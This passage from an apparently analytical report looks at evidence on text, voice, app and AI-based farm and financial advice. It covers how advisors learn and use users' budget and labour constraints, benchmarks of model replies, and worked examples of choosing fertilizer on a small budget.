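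Farmers who already knew about lime also responded. In the three trials with the relevant data, the effect on lime was about 4 points larger among farmers who had heard of it before, a difference on the edge of significance. The value-of-information formula assigns no value to a message whose content the user already knows, so it leaves out the effect of reminders. Messages may therefore still help well-informed users, even if new facts would not.

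### What improved the texts

Sending more texts helped a little. One Acre Fund varied the number of texts at random, and each extra text raised the odds of buying lime by 3% in Kenya and 5% in Rwanda. Nearly all of the gain came from the second text. In Kenya, a single lime text had no detectable effect, a second added about 2.4 percentage points, and the third, fourth and fifth added nothing detectable.

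More detailed texts taught farmers more, but trials didn't show that they made farmers more likely to use lime. In the 2016 trial, some farmers received general advice and others also received the acidity of soils in their area, prices and recommended quantities. The general texts raised knowledge of lime's purpose by 6.6 points and the detailed ones by 12.7, but the share of farmers following the lime advice rose by 1.9 points with the general texts and 1.6 with the detailed ones. One Acre Fund's 2017 trial compared a plain text with one giving local acidity, the amount of lime to use and the expected return. The detailed version did 1 point better, with a margin of error of roughly 2.3 points either way, so the added detail could have doubled the effect of the plain text or slightly reduced it.

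Wording made little difference. One Acre Fund tested messages that stressed higher yields, encouraged experiments, compared farmers with their neighbours or tried to build their confidence, and none reliably beat the basic text. The clearest result was that addressing texts to "your family" instead of "you" reduced lime purchases by 1.6 percentage points.

The 2017 joint trial also tested phone calls. Some farmers got a call from a field officer as well as the texts, and others could request one, though only 13% of them did. The calls made more farmers aware of lime than texts alone did, but neither the calls nor the offer of one clearly increased purchases. The officers could clear up questions but had no new information to offer.

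A language model can most easily add local detail, tailored wording and conversation to a text-message service, so these results should lower expectations for that kind of personalisation. The photo-based advice in India and Kenya, which did no better than generic advice, is further evidence for this. But these experiments tailored the advice to the field or the reader's psychology. The detailed texts told a farmer how acid her area was and how much lime to apply, but didn't take into account how much cash she had that week or include a cheaper option in case she had too little. The experiments therefore don't measure what an advisor could achieve by choosing a different action for a user who can't afford the standard one.

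### Why small studies looked mixed

Before these six trials, reviewers had called the evidence on phone advice mixed, because some programmes changed behaviour and others apparently didn't. The results in the table could also look mixed, because KALRO's texts appear to have reduced lime purchases, the 2016 trial found no significant effect, and the other four found clear gains.

The two trials without a significant result are also the two smallest. KALRO's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, larger than the 2-point effect the trial was meant to detect. If its texts did add 2 points, a trial that size would still produce a negative estimate about one time in five, and would find a significant gain only about one time in seven. Its 95% range for the odds ratio, 0.53 to 1.42, includes 1.22. KALRO's trial had too few farmers to detect such an effect reliably, so its lack of a significant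 result doesn't show that the public agency failed where the social enterprise succeeded.

Fabregas and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all six programmes had the same odds ratio. With only six trials, that is a weak test, and an alternative analysis attributes 57% of the variation in the lime results to chance, so some of the differences may be real. All six trials involved maize farmers in western Kenya or Rwanda and organisations that farmers knew. An unfamiliar company sending texts in another country can't assume it would achieve an odds ratio of 1.22.

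### What farmers reported and what they bought

In the 2017 joint trial, the texts raised the share of farmers who followed the lime advice by 7.4 percentage points according to the survey and by 3.1 percentage points according to the coupons. Across the four trials with both measures, the odds ratio from surveys was 1.19 times the odds ratio from records.

Some of the gap may come from lime that farmers bought elsewhere. About a third of the farmers in the 2017 joint trial also took part in One Acre Fund's programmes, and these farmers were more likely to report using lime without redeeming the coupon. But some farmers also seem to have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. Those who reported using lime without redeeming a coupon were more likely to be unable to name any shop. Among farmers who did name one, 17% of this group named a shop that had no lime in stock that season,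 compared with 9% of the others. The true effect probably lies between the two figures, and Fabregas and colleagues use the lower one.

For fertilizer, the surveys showed far more use than the coupon records did, but not larger effects. In KALRO's control group, 81% of farmers reported using a recommended fertilizer and 41% redeemed a coupon for one. Coupon records miss whatever farmers buy at shops that haven't signed up, so a team that relies on them should recruit as many local shops as it can.

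### A voice service that farmers used for hours

Advice might change behaviour more if people could ask questions, which one-way text messages don't allow. The closest test of this from before language models is a two-year trial with 1,200 cotton-growing households in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2020). Two-thirds of the households got free access to Avaaj Otalo, a phone service that sent a weekly recorded message about weather, pests and crops. Farmers could also call in, record a question in their own words and hear a recorded answer from an agronomist. Half of the households with access were also invited to one in-person training session a year, which rarely made any difference.

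Farmers used the service heavily compared with similar services. Nearly 90% called in, 40% asked a question, and the average household spent seven hours on the service over two years. More than half of the questions were about pests. Farmers are more likely to have questions about insects in their fields than about lime, which may explain why these farmers called so readily while Kenyan farmers hardly used their lime hotlines. Trust in phone advice rose by almost 6 points on a ten-point scale.

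Behaviour changed much less. An index of recommended cotton inputs rose by about 0.13 standard deviations. The service raised the use of one recommended cotton seed by 6 percentage points, and of one recommended pesticide by about the same. Farmers reported these changes themselves, and the gains in the indices lose statistical significance when Cole and Fernando adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. Households with the service spent 8% more on inputs. They harvested 3 kg more cotton per acre on a base of 695 kg, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

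The estimated effect on yearly farm profit was a gain of about 1,900 rupees, but the 95% range runs from a loss of 5,000 to a gain of 8,800. The service cost $7 per farmer for nine months, or a few hundred rupees, so the trial couldn't show whether it paid for itself many times over or lost farmers money. Farmers were willing to pay about $2 for that period. Cole and Fernando expect the cost to fall with scale, and cite about $2 a year for a similar service in Odisha with almost 600,000 farmers.

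The Gujarat trial covers the early steps between advice and action unusually well, because farmers used the service, trusted it and could ask about their own problems. If use, trust or relevance had been the main obstacle, recommended practices should have spread much further. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested the Odisha service with 13,675 rice farmers, more than eleven times as many as in the Gujarat trial. Writing in Devex, the researchers report that the service helped farmers cope with weather shocks, an effect that a trial the size of the Gujarat one could easily miss. Cole co-founded Precision Development, which helped design the Odisha service, and Kremer, of the text-message study, sits on the organisation's board.

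### Forty points in Uttar Pradesh

A newer Indian trial reports effects on a different scale. In *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions*, Mishra, Roopa and Bhatt (2026) compared three ways of delivering the same soil and water conservation advice to 1,760 households in 160 villages of eastern Uttar Pradesh. In 40 villages, trained agents presented the digital content and gave demonstrations. In another 40, farmers used an app alone. A third 40 got both the app and an agent, which the researchers call phygital, and the last 40, the control group, got neither. Interviewers surveyed the households in 2023 and 2025, and the researchers compared the change in each group with that in the control villages.

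With the app, alone or with an agent, the share of households reporting drainage ditches rose by 40 to 49 percentage points more than in the control villages. The gain was 19 to 23 points for mulching and 6 to 9 for crop rotation. Agents without the app had smaller effects. The use of practices that most households already followed, such as earth embankments and manure, changed little.

The largest of these effects is about twenty times that of the Kenyan and Rwandan texts, though digging ditches is much harder than buying a bag of lime. Only 45% of households in the app-only villages owned a smartphone, so for the app alone to raise the share digging ditches by 40 points, nearly every household with a smartphone would have had to dig them because of it, or many neighbours would have had to copy them. Mishra and colleagues note that many families have one smartphone, often in the hands of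 a schoolchild.

Misreporting is a more likely explanation for much of the gain. The researchers measured adoption by asking farmers, after the programme had promoted these practices for two years, and there are no sales records to check the answers about ditches. The paper's abstract also contradicts its results by listing drainage ditches and crop rotation among the practices that showed little additional improvement. The survey covered 29 practices, and the paper concentrates on those that improved. It also reports gains for practices that the researchers added only in the second survey, which have no earlier figures for comparison.

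The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, describes the same four-group design in 160 Ugandan villages. Interviewers there could resolve much of the uncertainty by visiting a random sample of fields to look for the ditches. Until someone does that, the Uttar Pradesh results are weak evidence that an app with an agent works better than either one alone, and they don't justify expecting gains of 40 points.

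### Whether 2 points is enough

Small effects add up when sending advice to another person costs almost nothing. A ministry that texts a million farmers at 3 cents each spends $30,000 and gets about 20,000 extra adopters. If the estimate for lime is right, farmers gain about $250,000 in a season. Few programmes with larger effects per person can reach a million people on that budget. The texts didn't lead farmers to buy less of other inputs, and there was little sign that they worked better for men, for better-educated farmers or for those with more land. In Rwanda, lime purchases rose slightly among farmers without phones whose group members received texts.

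But 980,000 farmers would do what they were going to do anyway, and sending more texts would hardly help, since those after the second added almost nothing. The ministry would also have to renew the effect each season. The texts mostly change what farmers do when they are already close to acting, because the gain in percentage points is smallest where almost nobody uses the input, which is often where farmers are poorest. A minister who can say the texts reached a million farmers may also feel less pressure to pay for the credit or the supply of inputs that the other farmers would need.

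The cost argument also weakens as the service becomes more elaborate. Digital advice costs an average of $1.75 per farmer per year, according to the Devex piece. If a service at that price led 2 in 100 farmers to adopt one practice, each extra adopter would cost $87.50, and the service would need more than five times the estimated benefit of the texts to break even. It could reach that by helping with many decisions a year or by finding actions that more of its users can afford. An AI advisor that only delivers the standard recommendation more fluently would cost as much as a conversational service but, on this evidence, have roughly the effect of two text messages.

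## Learning the user's constraints and checking that the model uses them

To fit its advice to a user's budget, an AI advisor has to learn the budget and then use it. People often leave such facts out, and a model that has them may still give the same advice it would have given without them.

### What people leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK doctor-written descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants had to decide how urgently to seek care and name the conditions they suspected. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used their normal methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

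When the models received the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at judging urgency.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message contained only part of the information the model needed. Users added more symptoms later in 7 of these, sometimes because the model asked, and never did in the other 9. The sample is small, but these users left out information even though they had a written description to draw on.

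Incomplete messages were only part of the problem. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they were given the full description. At least another 34 points were lost because people didn't include the right suggestion in their final answer. Better questions from the model could therefore recover less than half of the loss. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions.

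People are just as brief about money. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI advisor, including any details that might help it, and then to ask for advice on spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. Participants knew that the model had no other information about them, so everyday questions probably contain even less. MIT Sloan gives the example of someone who asks where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards, without mentioning debts or rent.

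A model that doesn't know a user's constraints can ask about them or guess. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, asked ChatGPT 20 money questions, including one about a 50-year-old couple with $100,000 saved for retirement. ChatGPT advised the couple to save more than $30,000 a year without asking what they earned. Chatbots can also give advice so general that it hardly depends on the user. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), people who were over budget and in some debt asked chatbots how to stretch their money and got tips such as buying store-brand cereal. Almost anyone can follow that tip, but it does little for a household in debt.

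Giving a model the missing facts is not always enough. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated the lives of people who followed the advice of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, every year. When the simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model advised them to cut spending by about as much, even if they had ample savings. Adding each person's age, income, employment and savings to the messages barely changed the advice after a job loss. The advice improved when the researchers replaced the messages with a structured prompt that also told the model to act as a professional advisor trained in planning over a lifetime.

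The structured prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Users shouldn't have to write such a prompt. The designer can put the instructions into the system once, for example by telling the model to compare the cost of each option with the money the user has.

### Where an advisor can get the facts

An advisor has other sources besides the user's own messages, and each has its own costs.

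| Source | What it is good for | Effort | Likely errors | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user | Cash, labour and permission right now | The user's time, for every question | Misunderstandings, answers meant to save face | The user decides what to disclose |
| Stored profile | Plot size, crops, soil | Filling it in once, then updating it | Out of date, or about the wrong person | A lasting record that others may see |
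| Local price and stock data | Which products are on sale, and for how much | Regular calls or visits to shops | Stock changes from day to day | No personal data |
| Defaults from similar users | A starting guess | None for the user | Wrong for anyone unusual | The system infers things the user never said |
| An intermediary | Debts, family circumstances, land disputes | A person's working time | Favouritism, or an interest in a sale | A neighbour learns the user's business |

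An advisor should use price and stock data first, because they rule out options before it has asked the user anything. In IANS's *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (2026), the bank's president, Ajay Banga, describes a tool for women farmers in Uttar Pradesh. A farmer points her phone at a diseased leaf, and the tool names the disease and an insecticide that her local cooperative sells for 25 rupees, which she can order by pressing a button. Banga gave no figures on how often the orders go through, but a diagnosis with a price and a seller is much easier to act on than a diagnosis alone.

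Stored profiles work best for facts that change slowly. *From Pilots to Proof* (2026), from the food policy research institute IFPRI, describes how Maharashtra's MahaVISTAAR first built a shared base of data and farming knowledge, with advice tailored to each farmer's land, crops, soil and weather planned for later. A profile of this kind describes the field well but includes little about what the farmer can spend this week.

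Filling in profiles also takes farmers time and may worry them. IFPRI's *Beyond the algorithm* reports that farmers have to enter the same ID numbers, farm sizes and crop details repeatedly because the systems can't exchange data. Often nobody tells them who will see the data or whether it affects their subsidies, insurance or credit. A farmer who suspects that she could lose a subsidy by answering honestly has a reason to understate her means, and the advisor will then recommend something cheaper than she could afford.

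A profile can also describe the wrong person. If a tenant asks for advice and the advisor looks up the field in land records, it may find the landlord's details instead. Ramachandran's *Digitisation rush* discusses how AgriStack, India's system of farmer IDs and digital land records, could include tenants and women cultivators.

Facts about money are the most sensitive, and people worry about sharing them. The Week's *What not to share when using AI for personal finance help* advises readers to be careful about what they tell chatbots and where. Financial facts also go out of date fastest. A farmer's cash in March is a poor guide to her cash in June, so an advisor loses almost nothing by asking for the figure when it needs it and deleting it after the conversation.

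A model may apply defaults that nobody chose. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to otherwise identical messages. With the female label, the model recommended putting about half a percentage point less into diversified share funds. The effect is small, but the label gave no information about what the person could afford. Labels for race had no clear effect. A default based on the district, the month and the size of the plot is more relevant to what a farmer can afford. The advisor should state this default, for example by saying that it assumes she can spend about 500 shillings, so that she can correct it.

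An intermediary who visits the farm may know about a debt or a family quarrel that the farmer would not type into a phone. IFPRI's *Grounding AI in practice* observes that much AI farm advice is generic and argues that such advice should build on what person-to-person extension does well. But extension agents are scarce, so the intermediary may be an input dealer, who has a reason to overstate the farmer's budget when typing in a question for her.

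### What the prototypes in Kenya and Bihar hold

The five AI advisors that Collis and colleagues describe each have two parts. One handles the conversation, by phone line, WhatsApp or app, and converts between speech and text and between languages. The other classifies the question, fetches outside data if needed, and writes a reply based on a library of vetted documents, as Digital Green's early chatbot did.

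Collis and colleagues illustrate this with a bean farmer in Kenya's Embu County who phones to ask, in Swahili, when she should plant. The system transcribes the question, translates it into English, identifies it as a weather-dependent question about beans, and requests a forecast. The language model combines the forecast with a planting calendar from the library. The farmer hears the answer in Swahili 5 to 8 seconds after asking.

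The system has the farmer's crop, her county and the forecast. The teams also added soil maps for Kenya and, where available, market prices. None of the components that Collis and colleagues describe tracks her cash, her labour or the stock in her local shop. They hope that better models will, among other improvements, be able to ask users for missing information.

Starting with weather and soil data is reasonable, since one weather service or soil map covers every farmer in a county, while information about cash has to be collected from each farmer. But many users of the pilots said they didn't act on the advice because they lacked inputs or money, which weather and soil data don't cover. Digital Green, which built one of the five pilots, relies on extension agents and other people it trains to introduce farmers to its service. They could supply some of the missing information if the system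 had a way to record it.

### Which question to ask first

The value-of-information formula also suggests an order for questions. The advisor should first ask whatever could improve its recommendation most, given what it already has, and stop when the next answer is worth less than the trouble of giving it. If it has already looked up the place, the date, and local prices and stock, four questions cover most decisions:

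1. How much could you spend on this, and by what day?
2. Who could do the work, and for how many days?
3. Would you need anyone's permission?
4. (After the recommendation) Would anything stop you from doing this?

The advisor can skip the third question unless the action involves land, borrowing or selling something the family owns. The first question is about one purchase because the answer settles whether the user can afford it, and the user reveals less than they would by answering a question about income and debts.

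Suppose the armyworm farmer's local shop stocks the spray and she has four options besides leaving the crop alone. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | What it takes | Gain over doing nothing, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Spray the whole field | 2,000 shillings | 3,000 |
| Spray the worst rows | 600 shillings | 1,800 |
| Pick larvae off the whole field | Three days' work | 1,200 |
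| Pick larvae off the worst rows | A few spare hours | 500 |

Suppose also that 30% of farmers like her can spend 2,000 shillings or more, 30% can spend at least 600 but less than 2,000, and 40% can't spend 600. Half of each group can spare three days. A farmer who can't follow the recommendation does nothing and gains nothing.

If the advisor asks no questions, its best recommendation is to spray the worst rows, which 60% of farmers can afford. The average gain is 0.6 × 1,800 = 1,080 shillings. If it asks about money, it can recommend full spraying to the first group, partial spraying to the second and picking the whole field to the third, where half will manage it:

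0.3 × 3,000 + 0.3 × 1,800 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 1,680.

The question about money is therefore worth 600 shillings. If the advisor asks only about labour, it recommends picking the whole field to farmers who have the time and partial spraying to the others. The average gain is then 0.5 × 1,200 + 0.5 × 1,080 = 1,140 shillings, so the labour question is worth only 60. If one caller in twenty hangs up when she hears an extra question, the average falls to 0.95 × 1,140 = 1,083, and the benefit of asking falls to 3 shillings.

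The question about labour is worth more once the advisor learns that a farmer can't afford any spray. Asking it raises her expected gain from 600 to 0.5 × 1,200 + 0.5 × 500 = 850, because the advisor can recommend picking only the worst rows if she has no time for the rest. For farmers who can afford to spray, the question is worth nothing because spraying beats picking whatever they answer, so the advisor shouldn't ask it.

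The armyworm farmer says that she has 200 shillings and that her sister can help for three days. The advisor recommends picking the whole field and asks whether anything would stop her. She says she would rather wait until Saturday, when a neighbour will repay her 500 shillings. With 700 shillings, she can spray the worst rows and gain 1,800 instead of 1,200, if the spray still works by then. When the advisor first asked about her money, she counted only what she had on hand, so that question should have included the last day on which spraying would help.

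Delays are a problem on phone calls. All the teams in Kenya and Bihar struggled to get voice replies consistently below 5 seconds, and one had to cut its average delay 25-fold to get it just under 10 seconds. Three questions with a 10-second delay each add half a minute of silence to a call.

The advisor can save a question by offering the farmer two options with their prices and asking which one she could manage this week. She is the best judge of what she can afford. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had a different task, because they had to judge which diagnosis was right, and they chose poorly among the models' suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%.

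### Whether models use a constraint they have been told

Advice has to reflect the constraints a user has stated. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tests this with the Goal Displacement Benchmark. Goal displacement occurs when a reply offers warmth and reassurance in place of the practical help the user asked for. In one example, a person who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A useful reply might suggest applying for unemployment benefits today and working out monthly spending, while a displaced reply tells the person to take time to process the loss and talk to friends.

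Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios covering health, money, careers, law, housing and other subjects. In 65, the user faces a hard constraint, a fact that makes the obvious answer wrong, such as an eligibility deadline. Another 65 include both a hard constraint and emotional distress, 35 include only distress, and 65 include neither. Eighteen models answered each scenario once, and the two researchers scored the 4,134 usable replies without seeing which model had written them.

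Each reply received up to three scores from 0 to 3. Goal fidelity measures whether the reply advances what the user wanted. Feasibility acknowledgment measures whether it identifies the hard constraint and takes it into account, and applies only to scenarios that have one. Displacement severity measures whether comfort has replaced substance. For this score, the scorer ignores every purely supportive sentence and looks at what remains. A reply fails if its average severity score is at least 2, meaning that what remains is noticeably thin.

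On the 130 scenarios with a hard constraint, failure rates ranged from 0% for five models to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights.

| Model | Constraint only | Constraint and distress | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.2% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
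| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 12.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.5% | 53.8% | 37.7% |

Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, mostly failed less. Across the 15 models with a rating, the rank correlation between rating and failure rate was −0.71. But GPT-4o had one of the stronger ratings and still failed on 17% of the constraint scenarios, while newer OpenAI models did far better. A team therefore can't infer how well a model handles constraints from its general ranking.

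This matters most for teams that choose a small model because it is cheap or can run on a phone. The three smallest open models failed 23.6% of the time on average. Some kinds of further training can help. Ariel and Laban compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model, at successive stages of training. On scenarios with both constraint and distress, the failure rate stayed at 52.3% after training on example answers, then fell to 13.8% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A team that trains a small model only on approved farming answers may therefore see no improvement in this failure rate.

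The failure rates are too narrow to capture the armyworm farmer's problem. A reply that recommends a spray she can't afford could pass the deletion test because it contains plenty of practical advice, but it would lose points on feasibility acknowledgment. Ariel and Laban keep the two scores separate for this reason, and a team using the benchmark to choose a model should look at the feasibility score first.

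Every hard constraint in the benchmark is stated in the user's message or can be inferred from it. A score of 0% therefore doesn't show that a model would notice a missing fact or ask about it. GPT-5.4 could pass all 130 scenarios and still recommend the expensive spray to a farmer who hadn't mentioned money. The benchmark also scores only the first reply, so asking a question doesn't raise a model's score, even if the answer would improve its next reply.

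### Advice that looks safe until the judge sees the user

An evaluator who doesn't know the user can't tell whether that person can follow the advice or could be hurt by it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference knowing the user makes. They collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and money and used a language model to turn them into general questions, six on each of eight themes such as managing debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions.

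For each theme, people who said they worked in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as low income, heavy debt, chronic illness and no one to turn to. Each profile listed 14 facts about the client.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included suitable warnings. It scored the same answers with and without the client's profile. Without the profile, the average was about 5, which means safe on this scale. With the profile, the average was 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability clients. For medium-vulnerability clients, it stayed about the same on money and fell to 4 on health. For high-vulnerability clients, it fell to 3, "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and both subjects.

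The researchers then tested whether the gap would close if users said more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. In one version, they chose the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in another, those regular AI users said they would most likely mention. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts on health and 3.75 on money. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile.

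The remaining gap may exist because the models lacked facts that mattered, since they saw at most five of the 14, or because they had the right facts and did not use them. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by giving the models all 14. The job-loss results in the finance study suggest that unused facts explain at least part of the gap.

It is also unclear how far to trust the scores, because Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare the judge with human experts. The judge may give lower scores when a client is poor, ill and isolated, whatever the advice says. The researchers could have tested this by giving the judge vulnerable profiles irrelevant to the question and seeing whether the scores still fell. They also designed the highly vulnerable clients to be at risk, so some drop was bound to appear. The direction of the effect is believable, but the size of the drop,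 two points, depends on the judge, its instructions and the scale.

Other work gives mixed support for model judges. Ariel and Laban had GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 score their replies and compared the scores with those of two outside human raters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the result was 0.72 for feasibility acknowledgment but only 0.49 for displacement. Collis and colleagues found that a model judge matched agronomists' ratings of farm advice better than other automatic measures did, though the correlations were only low to medium. Model judges can therefore help a team find answers to examine more closely, but people should make the final comparison.

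Kempermann and colleagues also tested single questions, whereas in a longer conversation a model could ask for the facts it lacks. What users disclose may differ from what they say they would.

### Testing an advisor before launch

A team can use sets of nearly identical questions to test whether an advisor learns the user's constraints and uses them. For each common question, the team writes one version in which the user has 200 shillings and another in which she has 5,000, and checks whether the recommendation changes as it should. A third version omits the amount, and the advisor passes if it asks how much she has or offers options for different budgets. A fourth changes only a detail that should not matter, such as the user's sex, and the recommendation should stay the same.

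The team should run every version several times, because a single pair of answers can differ by chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent each message to the model five times, the recommended yearly spending typically varied by about $3,200 (one standard deviation).

Human reviewers need the same context as the advisor. Agronomists who rated answers for Collis and colleagues gave every model high marks, with no significant differences between models. Collis and colleagues also found it hard to write questions with one right answer, because the answer often depends on the previous crop, the fertilizer already applied and what the farmer can get and afford. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes a more demanding review of Digital Green's FarmerChat in India and Kenya, in which reviewers check whether recommendations are technically accurate and whether they fit farmers' budgets,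 available labour and local supply of inputs. The final results are not out yet, but farmers report that they sometimes can't get the exact product FarmerChat recommends, such as a particular brand of fertilizer.

Reviewers can use a list of what local shops sell to check supply, but they can judge affordability only if they know the particular farmer's circumstances. The team could ask all reviewers to score the same answers and give only half of them a card with the farmer's cash, available labour and nearest shop. The difference between the two groups' scores would show how many unworkable recommendations an ordinary review misses. This test would also provide the human comparison that *Safe for Whom?* lacks.

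Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. So before any field trial, the team should record some conversations with real users and then ask each person what they could have spent and done that week. If half of all users leave out something that would have changed the advice, the team can use 30 conversations to estimate that share as between roughly 30% and 70%. That is too imprecise to compare two versions of the advisor, but enough to show whether it needs to ask more questions.

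## Choosing a recommendation the user can carry out

An advisor that shrinks the standard recommendation to fit a farmer's budget of 2,000 shillings usually wastes some of her money, because the best plan for a small budget tends to leave out whole parts of the ideal plan.

### The best plan on a small budget

The advisor has to find the plan with the highest average benefit among those that meet four limits:

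1. At every date, the user has spent no more than the cash she has had by then.
2. In every week, the plan needs no more work than she and her helpers can do.
3. She can buy every input nearby, in time to use it.
4. In a bad year, she loses no more than she could bear.

The first three limits, along with any rights the plan requires, describe her feasible set. The fourth rules out plans that she could carry out but that might ruin her.

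Suppose a farmer with an acre of maize can buy three products in 25 kg bags: urea, potash (which supplies potassium), and a compound fertilizer that supplies several nutrients. The numbers are invented, and the gains are averages over good and bad years.

| Bag | Price (shillings) | Value of extra maize (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| Urea, first bag | 1,500 | 3,600 |
| Urea, second bag | 1,500 | 2,100 |
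| Compound, first bag | 1,750 | 3,000 |
| Compound, second bag | 1,750 | 2,000 |
| Potash, one bag | 1,500 | 1,800 |

Every bag returns more than its price, so a farmer with enough cash should buy all five for 8,000 shillings, for a profit of 4,500. A farmer with only 2,000 shillings can afford a quarter of this plan, which is half a bag each of urea and compound and a quarter of a bag of potash. If the dealer agreed to open the bags, and half a bag brought half the gain of a full one, she would make 1,750. She would make 2,100 by buying one full bag of urea instead, and she would have 500 shillings left.

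The best plan depends on her other limits. Farmers usually apply compound at planting and spread urea around the growing plants some weeks later. If she will earn another 1,500 shillings between planting and spreading the urea, she should buy a bag of compound now and a bag of urea later, for a profit of 3,350. If nobody can spread the urea in the right week, she should buy only the compound. And if she can't bear to lose more than 1,500 shillings in a year when the rains fail and fertilizer earns nothing, she should buy one bag of urea, even with the extra income.

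A team can use the same calculation to work out what a loan is worth to the farmer. If she borrowed 1,250 shillings at planting, she could buy both bags without waiting for other income, and her profit would rise from 2,100 to 3,350 shillings, an increase of 1,250 before interest.

A language model can collect the limits in conversation and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program, which in this example has only 18 combinations of bags to check. Estimating the gains is harder, but mistakes in the estimates matter less when the budget is small. If every gain in the table were a third lower, the ideal plan would shrink from five bags to two because the other three would lose money, but one bag of urea would still be the best use of 2,000 shillings.

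### Rice farmers who spent the same money better

Tools that calculate fertilizer for a particular field have existed since the 1990s, but most of them ignored what the farmer could pay. *Progress in research on site-specific nutrient management for smallholder farmers* (Chivenge, Zingore and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method. It starts from a target yield, calculates how much of each nutrient the crop needs to reach it, subtracts the amount the soil and irrigation water provide, and recommends fertilizer for the rest. One of these tools, Nutrient Manager for Rice, asked farmers in the Senegal River valley about their location, rice variety, irrigation, previous crop, past yields and fertilizer use. In 102 fields, its recommendations raised yields by 19 to 36%. But it asked nothing about money, so a farmer who could afford only half of the recommended fertilizer had to decide what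 to buy without the tool's help.

RiceAdvice, an Android app from the research centre AfricaRice, recommends which fertilizers to use, how much, and when. It can start from either the farmer's budget or a target yield based on last season's harvest, and it works offline.

*One Size Fits All?* (Arouna, Michler and colleagues, 2021) tested the app with 700 rice-growing households in 35 villages of Kano State in Nigeria. In the control group, extension agents gave everyone the same standard fertilizer advice. In a second group, agents used the app to give each household its own recommendation. A third group got the app's recommendation and a grant covering all the recommended fertilizer. The figures below are differences from the control group, per hectare, over the 2016 and 2017 seasons.

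| Group | Rice yield | Profit | Fertilizer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| App advice | +250 kg (7%) | +$120 (10%) | −9 kg, indistinguishable from zero |
| App advice and grant | +730 kg (20%) | +$275 (23%) | −32 kg (9%) |

Farmers in Kano earned more from personal advice alone, without using more fertilizer, but in the Tanzanian soil-test trial, advice without a voucher did almost nothing. This is probably because the Kano farmers were already spending heavily. Their fields were irrigated, and the control group used 367 kg of fertilizer per hectare, while hardly any of the Tanzanian farmers used any. A farmer who already buys fertilizer can follow better advice by buying a different mix or spreading it at a different time.

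The grant nearly tripled the yield gain, even though farmers who received it used less fertilizer than the control group. The extra gain must therefore have come from getting closer to the recommended products and timing. Chivenge and colleagues similarly conclude that farmers need better access to inputs before they can follow the recommendations precisely. Because the grant addressed both a shortage of cash and a shortage of the right products in the shops, we can't tell from the trial how much each one mattered.

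The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of asking about the budget, because no group received personal advice that ignored money. The 7% is the gain from the whole app, delivered in person by an agent, over standard advice. That is still a better result for personalisation than the photo-based service in India and Kenya achieved. The RiceAdvice recommendation was probably easier to act on, because it mostly redirected money farmers were already spending.

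Researchers in Burkina Faso had found the same kind of gain earlier. On an irrigation scheme at Bagré, they calculated that farmers should use more nitrogen and less phosphorus and potassium than the official recommendation, at the same total cost. Over four seasons, this plan earned farmers about $160 more per hectare each season, after fertilizer costs, than either the official recommendation or their usual practice. Farmers didn't adopt the exact doses but, according to Chivenge and colleagues, they did adopt the principle of buying more urea and less compound fertilizer. A plan based on a simple principle can therefore help even people who follow it only roughly.

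### Algorithmic recourse and the cost of a change

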